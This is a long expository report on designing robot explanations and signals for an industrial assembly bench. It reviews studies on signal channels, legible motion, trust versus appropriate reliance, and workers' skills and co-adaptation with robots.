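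In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people worked with a robot to fill a shelf. The robot sometimes failed and then explained how they could help. Whether people resolved the failure depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation, and their satisfaction also depended on what the robot had told them earlier. At the grinder bench, "Stopped: box in the way" is detailed enough because anyone can see the box. A gripper that has lost air pressure looks normal, so its message has to include what to do.

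The channel also limits how long a message can be. "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard. Press the button if you have finished" takes about 4 seconds to say, and an unnecessary wait lasts only 5 seconds. On a screen, an experienced worker can recognise the message at a glance and press the button.

### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Most useful for | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | An urgent instruction to someone looking at the work | The hall is noisy, or a neighbour thinks the message is for them |
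| Screen | The reason for a stop | The worker can't look up, or the screen is out of view |
| Light on the arm | A change of state at the edge of the worker's vision | It has more than a few meanings to remember |
| Projection on the bench or floor | Showing everyone where a robot will go | The light is bright, or hands and parts block the beam |
| Headset | A preview of a complicated movement | The worker needs peripheral vision or works a full shift |
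| Movement | Which part the arm is reaching for | The worker isn't watching, or wants to know why |

Words are the clearest signal when people can see or hear them. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Viewers were right 88% of the time with text, 82% with speech, 58% with lights and 44% with body movements. With no signal, they were right 14% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the six answers. However, text such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly gave the answer, and the viewers had nothing else to do. An assembler looking at a screw would miss much of what these viewers saw.

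CoBot Studio, an Austrian project that ran from 2019 to 2022, reached the opposite result on lights and movement. *Praxis-Guidelines zur Gestaltung von Mensch-Roboter-Zusammenarbeit* (Mara, Busch and Meyer, 2023) reports the project's first experiment, in which 122 people played a virtual-reality game with a cobot arm on a mobile base. Over six attempts, they had to predict where the robot was heading.

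| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Movement | 65% |
| Movement and light | 55% |
| Light | 52% |
| None | 46% |

Each team designed its own signals, so neither experiment shows that light or movement is better in general. Workers can easily understand a light that works like a car's indicator, but they have to learn a new colour code. Mara and colleagues recommend movement partly because factories are already full of lamps and sounds, which is a reasonable argument for using it to show where a robot is heading.

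Using two channels at once does not guarantee a better result. In CoBot Studio, people predicted less accurately with movement and light together than with movement alone. Cohen and colleagues found that combining signals made viewers slightly more confident but no more accurate than one clear signal did. A second channel still makes sense as a backup, for example when a worker may be facing away from the screen.

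The position of a light also matters. *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays* (2025) cites research in which a ring of LEDs on a robot's arm was easy to notice and caused little confusion. The differences were not statistically significant, but putting the light on the arm is sensible because a worker watching the gripper will see a light beside it sooner than a lamp on a pole.

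A headset can show much more. *Mixed-Reality (MR) Enhanced Human–Robot Collaboration* (2025) tested four kinds of preview on 10 people assembling toy planes with a two-armed cobot. The previews played before the robot moved, then disappeared. With every preview, all 10 people chose the most efficient parts to start with, while only four had done so without a headset. An animation of the robot's whole arms worked best overall.

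Everyone did the round without a headset first, though, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Several participants complained that the headset narrowed their peripheral vision. With three of the four previews, most people also kept further from the robot than they had without the headset. Keeping further away would be a serious drawback at the grinder bench, where the worker drives screws into a housing that the arm is holding.

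### Legible movement

In 2013, Dragan and colleagues put into mathematical form how clearly a reach reveals its target. In the fuller version by Dragan and Srinivasa, a path gets this score:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, and f(t) is a weight such as T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The score is therefore an average of P over the whole movement, with early moments counting more.

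To find P, the model assumes that people expect efficient movement, so a goal is more probable if the path so far is an efficient way to reach it. Suppose the guard and the disc lie in two bins 18 cm apart, and the gripper starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. If efficiency means a short path, the formula reduces to:

P(guard) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25 × (distance to disc − distance to guard)))

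The distances are in centimetres, and 0.25 is an assumed value for how strongly the worker expects a direct reach. Halfway along the direct path, the gripper is 20.5 cm from the guard and 24.1 cm from the disc, so P is 0.71. A path that first swings 15 cm out to the guard's side gives the worker better evidence:

| Progress towards the tray | Weight | P on the direct path | P on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
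| 10 cm | 3 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The direct path is 41 cm long and the detour 46 cm. At 0.25 m/s, the detour takes 0.2 seconds longer, but the worker is 80% sure of the target after 0.6 seconds instead of 1.0. The detour is worth the extra time only if someone needs to know the target before the part arrives, for example because the worker might want to stop the arm from bringing the wrong part.

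Moving the bins further apart would also make the direct path clearer, without slowing every reach. Bin layout matters even more with three bins in a row, where the straight path is the most legible for the middle bin because a swing to either side suggests a different part.

The experiments support the idea only modestly. Online viewers watched videos of a dot, a robot or a person reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video when they knew which. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, a small effect. The robot's direct reach matched people's expectations no better than its curved one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what path they would expect from the robot, each described a different one.

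A detour can also be too large. In a test with 297 people, larger detours made the goal clearer up to a point, then gave no further gain. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one. Their method can also push a path closer to an obstacle to make the goal clearer, so at the bench the safety function must be able to override any detour.

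For close work, CoBot Studio tested turning the arm's base joint or gripper, or both, towards the target at the start of the movement. People could identify the target earlier than with a conventional movement, but they were no more accurate and didn't finish the shared task any faster. This method would suit the grinder bench because the arm doesn't need a longer path.

All of this depends on the worker watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) represents inattention with a number that makes the observer's probabilities more even. In the two-bin example, doubling this number lowers the averages to 0.60 for the direct path and 0.71 for the detour.

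They also tested real encounters between people and a mobile robot in a hallway, in two studies of 45 people each. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. Legible movement helped people walk smoothly even when they were distracted, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit. A cart that brings parts to the bench should therefore signal early which side of the aisle it will take.

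### When workers stop paying attention

People who get too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore them all. This alert fatigue could easily develop at the grinder bench. If the worker calls for the disc early every time, the arm waits at all 80 handovers in a shift. The illustrative requirements allow at most 8 unnecessary waits, so if every wait triggered a message, at least 72 messages would tell the worker only that they are still tightening the guard.

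The screen can still show the reason each time if it does so silently. A worker who has finished will look up anyway when the disc doesn't come. The designer can save the sound for stops that the worker didn't expect and can do something about, such as one caused by a box in the arm's path.

Workers who have stopped reading the messages take longer to press "finished" after an unnecessary wait, or press it out of habit while they are still tightening. The system can count these late and early presses across the whole line without recording who was at the bench. The remedy is to show fewer messages or make the important ones look different.

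Workers may also ask a colleague why the arm has stopped, even though the answer is on the screen. The log won't record this, so someone has to watch the bench or ask the team. The cause may be unclear wording, in which case showing the message less often won't help.

Other workers pause at every alert because they can't tell a routine message from a warning. A 2-second pause at each of 80 handovers adds 160 seconds, which cancels 40% of the time saved by calling for the disc early. Introducing a separate sound during training and using it only for urgent stops should reduce these pauses.

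## Measuring the effect of explanations on trust and performance

Every message at the grinder bench takes at least a moment of the worker's attention, so whoever builds the bench needs to know whether the messages improve the work. People can like a message that makes them worse at spotting the system's mistakes, so the easiest test, asking workers whether they like the messages, is not enough.

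### What to measure

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. People rate statements such as "the robot is trustworthy", often from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the answers. This measures an attitude that a camera can't record directly. But people normally answer after the task, so the average can hide a sudden loss of trust and a quick recovery. The score also doesn't show whether people trust the system too much or too little. A rating of 5 out of 7 may be too low for an arm that never drops a part and far too high for a camera system that mislabels one action in three.

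Behaviour matters more for safety and output. Researchers can record how long a worker watches the arm, how quickly they react, and whether they stop when something goes wrong. But one behaviour can have several causes. A worker may watch the arm closely out of distrust, or because it is their first day.

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also need to know when the system was right. They can then sort each decision into one of four groups, according to whether the system was right and whether the worker followed it. Suppose the arm waits at each of the 80 handovers in a shift and the screen shows "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard. Press the button if you have finished." The message is right 72 times and wrong 8 times. Leaving the button alone counts as following the message, and pressing it within 5 seconds counts as overruling it.

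| | Followed | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Message right | 70 | 2 |
| Message wrong | 2 | 6 |

This worker followed 70 of 72 right messages (97%) and 2 of 8 wrong ones (25%). The gap between the two rates is 72 percentage points:

gap = share of right outputs followed − share of wrong outputs followed

A worker who never touched the button would follow every message, right or wrong, so the gap would be zero. That worker would still respond correctly 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the worker in the table, because the message is usually right. Overall accuracy therefore hides most of the difference between them. However, the gap treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Pressing the button too early wastes 20 seconds at this bench, so a team should also report the four counts.

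The worker who never touches the button may well give the system the higher trust rating, so higher trust isn't a success in itself. If a new message makes people follow right and wrong outputs more often by the same amount, it has raised trust without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

The strongest factory evidence comes from a visual inspection task that didn't involve a robot. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The analysis covered 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience. Each worker judged the same 200 pictures of circuit boards, for a total of 9,600 assessments, and saw each picture next to one of a faultless board.

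Everyone saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The instructions said that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. Only 28 of the 200 boards were defective, so a worker who approved everything would be right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, and would give that worker a score of 50%.

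In a parallel online test, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The gaps in the last row follow from the published rates.

| | Factory workers: score only | Factory workers: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
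| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 80 | 96 | 30 | 33 |

The factory workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those without. Both groups took about 5 seconds per picture.

The rise in overruled mistakes, from 86.4% to 96.9%, is the most striking result on appropriate reliance, but it is based on very few pictures. The AI's scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The heatmap therefore helped each worker correct only about half a board more. It had a much larger effect when the AI was right, leading each worker to accept about ten more correct outputs. Without the heatmap, these experienced workers did worse than the AI would have done alone, and most of the benefit came from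 them no longer overruling an AI that was nearly always right.

Nobody had told the workers how accurate the AI was. Telling them might have produced part of the gain more simply, but it couldn't have shown them which five outputs to reject.

The kind of explanation also matters, because the heatmap shows workers where to look. They can compare that spot with the faultless board and settle the question in seconds. Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's point of view, because both groups saw the same score, but the location is new information for the worker. A test with untrained people recruited online supports this reading. They gained 6.3 points from the heatmap, nearly as much as the 7.7 points the factory workers gained, so using it doesn't seem to require much expertise.

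A radiologist can't identify a highlighted shadow by comparing it with a picture of a faultless product. The radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct outputs but also more of its wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. They were still more accurate overall because the AI was correct on 45 of the 50 images. They overruled fewer of its mistakes, but the drop was a third of an image per radiologist, which is too small to show that heatmaps made them less critical. The result does show that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection of the AI's errors.

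The design is strong for a factory study. Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, assigned people at random and used a copy of a real inspection task. But 14% of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see, and nobody worked for longer than 35 minutes. After a month of nearly perfect heatmaps, some workers might stop looking at the rest of the board.

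### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Eye tracking has shown this within a single experiment. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) reports two simulations of a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether a mould contained a faulty bar. They always saw the AI's verdict, and for half of the experiment they also saw highlights on the areas it was based on.

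The highlights made participants faster. They also helped participants decide correctly when the AI had found the fault and marked it in the right place. Highlights did harm when they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere. Participants then spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. Here the AI's verdict of "faulty" is right, but someone who checks only the highlighted area finds nothing wrong and may reject the verdict. Participants varied widely, so an average may hide some who always search the whole mould and others who stop at the highlight.

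For the grinder, this is a reason not to highlight one screw on the guard unless the system locates faults reliably. A prompt to check the whole guard takes longer to follow but doesn't steer the worker away from the real fault.

Mixed results are normal in this field. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar displays, found that they can improve performance but quite often have no effect or even reduce it. Benefits were rarer when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with written advice. In its five experiments on personnel selection, a non-industrial task, explanations didn't protect the 1,403 students and human resources employees from bad advice.

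Two meta-analyses estimate the average effect. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 16 studies of yes-or-no decisions. The effect size is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people).

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
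|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, and explanations add little on average. If workers' accuracy typically varied by 8 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise it by less than one point. The effect for the Siemens workers is about 1.0 on the same scale, more than ten times the average of 0.09.

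Weak studies account for some of the optimism about explanations. In the comparison with AI alone, Haag found an effect of 0.38 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.07 in those with a low risk. A larger analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), reached similar conclusions from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in its comparison with AI alone. Neither analysis found that the type of explanation made a significant difference, so there is little reason to expect that replacing a heatmap with a list of similar examples would improve a disappointing system.

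The Siemens result came from a careful experiment, and these averages don't refute it. An average near zero can include tasks where explanations help a lot and others where they do harm. But given these averages, a manufacturer shouldn't assume that its own station will resemble the Siemens one.

### Being asked or being told

A robot that explains itself is about to move near the worker, so people may care more about stopping it than about understanding it. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) compared the two directly. Twenty people sat working on a dot-to-dot puzzle inside a taped line about a metre away. Pepper, a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid robot secretly operated by an experimenter, had to come closer to scan the puzzle.

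Each person experienced four versions. In two, the robot asked for permission before it crossed the line, and in the other two it crossed without asking. It gave its reason in one version of each pair. People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked. Its explanations had no significant effect on trust, whether it asked or not.

The null result is fairly informative because the trust score included an item on whether the explanation was helpful, which should have favoured the versions that had one. But a study of 20 people can easily miss a small effect. The robot that crossed without asking also gave its reason only afterwards. One participant said in an interview that the explanation should come before the crossing or not at all, and another said that the reason eased the discomfort but did not make the behaviour acceptable.

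The evidence for control is also flawed, because the experimenters had told everyone that no robot should cross the line. A robot that crossed without asking therefore both took away the person's choice and broke a rule, and the experiment can't separate their effects on trust. An arm that fetches the disc as agreed, without asking each time, might not reduce trust in the same way.

In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in virtual reality pull a lever to make a cobot fetch a package from a shelf. Its failures were either mild (the gripper didn't work) or severe (it knocked over another shelf). After half of the failures, a screen displayed information about the failure and what to do next. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 6 after each task.

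| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failure | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Severe failure | 2.35 | 2.76 |

After tasks in which the cobot did not fail, the average was 4.04. Failures without a message lowered it by about 1.5 points, and adding the message restored about 0.3. Participants' sense of autonomy fell by 0.9 points after failures without a message and recovered by about a quarter of a point with one. Both effects of the message were statistically significant, but each offset less than a third of the drop.

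The cobot failed in four of the six main tasks, so low trust ratings were reasonable. Glawe and colleagues didn't measure whether the message helped people decide when to rely on the cobot, because everyone had to fetch the package by the stairs after a failure. Most participants were young and highly educated, and only three worked in production. The message's effect on autonomy may still be a good reason to show one, since a worker who knows what to do next depends less on the machine.

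### A drop in trust that made people more careful

The clearest case against treating trust as the goal comes from a study in a model factory with a heavy-load robot. In *How to achieve human-centered automation*, Legler and Bullinger (2025) had 48 people use hand gestures to set a car's front axle carrier at a comfortable height, then fit eight fastening tapes to it while the robot held it. In some cycles, an experimenter secretly made the arm jerk in the opposite direction for about 10 seconds. Participants were instructed to stop and return to a safety zone if anything seemed abnormal.

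Half of the participants had a feedback system, and the other half did not. Lights on the robot turned orange during a failure, and a display showed a written warning along with the robot's current and future position.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the test scenarios, from 1 to 7 | 4.92 | 4.74 |
| Failures ignored, first staged failure | 47% | 5% |
| Failures ignored, second staged failure | 42% | 3% |

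Feedback lowered trust after failures, contrary to what the researchers had expected, and in one scenario the average fell to 3.72. Trust stayed high in the group without feedback, although the robot had malfunctioned in front of them. People in this group ignored nearly half of the failures, yet a company that judged the two systems by questionnaire would have chosen the one without feedback.

Legler and Bullinger measured ignored failures indirectly, counting a failure as ignored if the person started fitting tapes less than 8.5 seconds after the gesture phase began. Turning to read the display would have delayed people even if it didn't make them more careful, but the difference is so large that reading time is unlikely to explain all of it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the orange light from that of the written reason. More than two-thirds of the participants were probably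 students, and they may have assumed that nothing in an experiment could hurt them.

In the group without feedback, higher trust correlated only weakly with ignoring failures, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The evidence that feedback changed behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did so by lowering trust.

In two non-industrial studies, explanations had the opposite effect. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, put 82 people, mostly students, through a virtual military mission in which a robot left the planned route. Trust stayed stable when the robot explained why and fell when it said nothing. The explanations didn't increase workload, but the mission's outcome affected trust at least as much as they did. The silent robot also gave no other spoken updates, so some of the difference may come from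 hearing a voice.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 38 people playing a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave one. A questionnaire straight after the refusal would have missed this benefit, so the result can depend on when trust is measured.

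### Three claims about what matters

In the robot experiments, trust held up or recovered when the explanation gave a good reason for something puzzling, such as a changed route. It fell when the feedback drew attention to a fault. Calibrated trust should respond in both these ways, so a good explanation will sometimes lower trust, although many designers assume that explanations build it.

Control and reliability probably affect trust ratings more than explanations do. In the experiment by Glawe and colleagues, failures reduced trust by about five times as much as the message restored, and Welzel and colleagues found an effect of control but none of explanation. However, only one of these experiments compared control with explanation directly, and it did not separate control from rule-breaking. Control and explanation also depend on each other at the grinder bench. A "finished" button gives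 the worker control, but a worker who doesn't know that the arm is waiting for the guard has no reason to press it.

A third claim is that explanations help when they let people check the output. This claim fits the performance results best. The Siemens workers could compare a marked spot with a faultless board, but the radiologists had no similarly quick check. In the chocolate factory, people could check the highlighted area but could not easily tell whether the highlight was in the right place. The claim also explains how the average effect can be close to zero when some individual effects are large.

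However, none of these experiments varied how easy the output was to check, so the evidence is circumstantial. The AI also made fewer errors on the circuit boards (2.5% of outputs) than on the X-rays (10%), which could explain part of the difference. A simple, direct test would give two groups of inspectors the same heatmaps but show only one group the faultless board.

Until someone runs that test, making messages easy to check is probably the best choice for the grinder bench, partly because it costs little. For example, when the screen shows the message "the guard is on the wrong way round", it should also show the camera's picture of the guard beside a picture of one fitted correctly.

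### Estimating trust from movement

If questionnaires come too late, a robot could in principle estimate trust from how people move. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tested this with 14 people in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*. Each person held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. The arm varied its speed, its distance from the person and the height at which it poured. After each new movement, the person chose whether it or the best one so far inspired more trust.

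A motion-capture system tracked measures such as how far the head moved and whether the hand and arm moved at matching speeds. A button under the beaker recorded when the person lifted the beaker, which gave the reaction time. A combination of three models used the changes in these measures to predict the preferred movement with 84% accuracy.

That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on a new person. The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so the researchers added 630 artificial ones and gave each the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe this step as part of preparing the data, before splitting it into training and test sets. If they did it in that order, most of the test cases were artificial and followed a pattern that a model could easily learn. They also don't describe testing the models on people whose data was not used in training.

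The models predict which of two movements a person prefers, not how much the person trusts either one. Someone may prefer the slower movement and distrust both. The same behaviour can also indicate different preferences in different people. Across the group, paying less attention to the task usually went with preferring the new movement, but for one participant it was the reverse.

Campagna and colleagues want the robot to use such estimates to adapt its behaviour and foster trust. This is risky if the estimates are unrelated to the robot's reliability. An arm that keeps adjusting until people relax could produce the same complacency that Legler and Bullinger saw in people who ignored a jerking robot. It would be safer to use the estimates to find movements that startle people. A team could collect data from volunteers during development, then permanently set the arm's speed and its distance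 from people, and stop measuring.

### Designing a test for the grinder bench

A test on site should change one thing at a time. At the grinder bench, the team could compare two messages:

- "Waiting. Press the button if you have finished."
- "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard. Press the button if you have finished."

The arm, the camera system and the button are the same for both messages, so any difference in results comes from the reason given in the second. Comparing the second message with an amber lamp and no button would mix the effects of the reason, the instruction and the button. If both messages work equally well, the benefit comes from the button, and the shorter message is better.

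The system's natural mistakes may be too rare or too irregular to measure how workers respond to them. The team can stage some mistakes by keeping the label at "tightening" for a few seconds after the worker has finished. Staging 8 in 80 handovers matches the bench's limit on unnecessary waits, but the team must also count natural ones. The team should never stage an early arrival, and the scanner and force limits must work normally throughout. Workers should know beforehand that some waits will be artificial, but not which ones. This may make them more alert than usual, but it affects both messages equally.

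Because people differ so much, each worker should do a practice shift and then work one shift with each message. Half of the workers should start with the short message and half with the long one. Workers who start with the long message may still remember the reason it gave when they switch to the short one, so the team should also compare the two groups using only the first shift after practice.

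With 20 workers, the test would yield 160 staged waits per message. If they were all independent and workers overruled 85% of them, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. But one worker's responses tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 160 waits are worth far fewer:

effective number = 160 / (1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 67

The margin then grows to almost 9 points. Overruled mistakes at Siemens rose by 10.5 points, so a real benefit of that size could be hard to detect. Comparing each worker's results under the different messages reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the messages, but recruiting more workers still helps more than repeating the test with the same ones. A small factory may be able to detect only large effects.

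To fill in the four counts, two people who don't know which message was on the screen can watch video of the bench and judge whether the worker had really finished. The recordings and each person's results should stay with the test team, and worker representatives should agree in advance when to delete them. Otherwise, the test of the message becomes a rating of the workers, who may then press the button to look attentive.

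The team should also record the seconds lost per grinder and the number of times a worker presses the button too early. After each shift, workers can fill in a short questionnaire that covers their trust in the grip and in the labels separately. The message is not about the grip, so if workers trust the grip more when they get the longer message, they are responding to a general impression rather than to the message's content.

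Before the first shift, the team should write down what result would justify the longer message. For example, the criteria could be that workers overrule at least 10 percentage points more of the wrong waits, with no more than two early presses per shift and no extra time per grinder. Trust ratings should not be one of the criteria, although a sharp drop would be worth asking the workers about.

If the longer message passes, the team should repeat the measurements after about six weeks. By then, a worker at the bench will have seen the message more than 2,000 times. By contrast, the heavy-load robot experiment took each participant about an hour, and participants at Siemens inspected boards for at most 35 minutes.

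## Keeping workers able to adapt and take over

After six weeks at the grinder bench, a worker knows things about the arm that no screen displays: it brings the disc in from the left about three seconds after the screwdriver goes into its holder, and its camera system tends to go wrong when a sleeve hangs over the guard. The worker can reach for the disc without looking, until a software update changes the arm's route or replaces one weakness of the camera system with another. The worker then has to notice the change and learn the new behaviour. Workers also have to cope when the gripper loses air pressure, and build grinders without the arm when it is out of service.

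### What automation takes away

Bainbridge argued that people usually take over from an automated system when something has gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions from someone who is more skilled and less busy than average. But an operator who has only monitored the process for months has lost the fine timing that made them good at controlling it. They may overcorrect, and then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own actions.

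Knowledge fades as well, because people easily recall only what they use often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, and those in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical.

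Her argument applies only partly to the grinder bench. She was writing about process plants and cockpits, where automation can do the whole job for hours, and her paper doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. An assembler who drives the screws on 80 grinders a shift will keep that skill, but could lose the ones the station takes over, such as clamping the housing, planning which parts to fetch and checking the guard. Also, if the bench stops, only output is lost, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying while the crew works out what is wrong.

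Workers may also check less carefully even when they have lost no skill. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, a journal editorial, summarises an experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which people who searched for defects with a robot partner found fewer on average than people who searched alone. Practice without the robot might not help, since these people may simply have relied on it.

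Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. At the bench, a dirty lens could gradually double the number of unnecessary waits while workers got used to pressing "finished" more often. The station should count these corrections and alert maintenance when they become more frequent.

### When the robot adapts too

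*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as two parties working together and changing their behaviour or mental models at the same time. This can go wrong at the grinder bench. If a worker usually fits the side handle before the guard, the arm may learn to bring the handle first just as the worker has got used to the guard coming first.

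Suppose a new delivery order saves 2 seconds per grinder, but the worker loses 60 seconds in total while getting used to it. The saving makes up for the lost time after 30 grinders. If the arm makes one such change at the start of a shift of 80 grinders, it saves 100 seconds overall. If it changes the order every 20 grinders, each change loses 20 seconds overall.

People disagree about whether adaptive robots are less predictable. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), one participant liked the predictability of a robot with a constant speed and path, while another found the adaptive robot more predictable. Both views make sense. If an arm always slows when a hand comes near, its speed varies, but a worker who knows that rule can easily predict it and has to relearn the arm's behaviour only when the rule changes.

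Control also affects how safe people feel. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that tracks a person's changing intentions. Participants felt safer with a simpler version they fully controlled, although the tracking robot caused them less physical stress.

### Experiments on learning together

A person and a robot can limit relearning by adapting to each other before production starts. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) borrowed a method from human teams, whose members swap roles to learn each other's jobs. In their task, a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. During virtual training, one group of participants alternated between placing and drilling. The robot learned the person's habits from the placing rounds and how they wanted the drilling done from the drilling rounds. The other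 group always placed the screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad.

All 36 participants then worked with a real industrial robot. After cross-training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that people wanted, compared with 75% after training with ratings. The timing results come from 20 participants who preferred the same strategy. In the cross-trained group, the person and the robot moved at the same time for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds in the ratings group, an increase of 71%. People waited for 7.2 seconds instead of 10.2. Nikolaidis and Shah call this a 41% decrease, but their figures give 29%.

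These results don't show how much the people learned. Cross-training also gave the robot demonstrations of the drilling, and it may simply have learned more from these than it could from ratings. Cross-training took slightly longer, and the researchers didn't compare how long the two groups took to complete the task. The useful detail for the grinder bench is that the robot learned during training and then followed the resulting plan, so the worker didn't have to keep up with further changes.

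In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), the robot kept adapting during the task and also tried to change the person's mind. The model gives each person an adaptability α, the probability of switching to the robot's choice after a disagreement. The robot doesn't know α, so it considers several possible values and updates their probabilities when the person insists. In simplified form:

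P(α | person insists) ∝ (1 − α) × P(α)

If α is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, its average is 0.5. The average falls to 0.25 after the person insists once and to 0.17 after they insist again. The robot gives in when further disagreement would probably do more harm than the better choice would do good.

In one experiment, 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two bottles. Each person first chose a bottle to pick up, and the researchers then defined the other as the better choice. A robot that always went to the better bottle performed best, but people trusted it least. When the robot followed the person's preference, 15 of 17 people stayed with the worse bottle in all three trials. With mutual adaptation, 9 of 16 had switched to the better bottle by the last trial. The mutual-adaptation group trusted the robot significantly more than the group whose robot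 always went to the better bottle, and not significantly less than the group whose robot followed their preference.

The comparison of trust is flawed because the researchers told people in both adaptive groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, but don't mention giving the fixed-robot group this warning. Part of that group's distrust may have come from surprise. The model also assumes that adaptability stays constant during the task, but a worker who finds that insisting changes what the arm does may insist more often.

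Later work supports adaptation between repetitions of a job. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) describes a robot that learns how long each person takes over a task and how they move, then adjusts the schedule and its own path before the next cycle. In a study with 32 people, the adaptive system produced significantly better plans than non-adaptive ones on measures including efficiency and proximity, and it also did better on people's preferences. However, the method deliberately varies who does which task in the early rounds so that the robot can learn about the person. At the grinder bench, a new worker would be trying to learn about the robot during those same rounds.

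### Whether an explanation restores predictability

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested what a robot should say to get a person to change strategy. In an online task, 151 people chose which way to turn a table they and a robot were carrying out of a room. The robot preferred the direction that let its sensors see the door.

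| What the robot could say | People who switched to its strategy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The difference between 60% and 79% was not statistically significant. Trust was equivalent whether the robot gave the command or stayed silent. The researchers could not show equivalent trust when the robot claimed to know best, which several people doubted, but that doesn't prove that trust fell. When the robot dropped "I think" in a follow-up, 90% switched, which was not a significant improvement either.

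This is weak evidence against explanations, because the robot never gave its actual reason. A reason such as "I can't see the door from this side" would have been much more informative. The researchers cite driving research in which people did better when a car announced an obstacle ahead, and they note that the people carrying the table could not check the robot's claim. The experiment also measured whether people followed the robot, not whether they could predict its next move.

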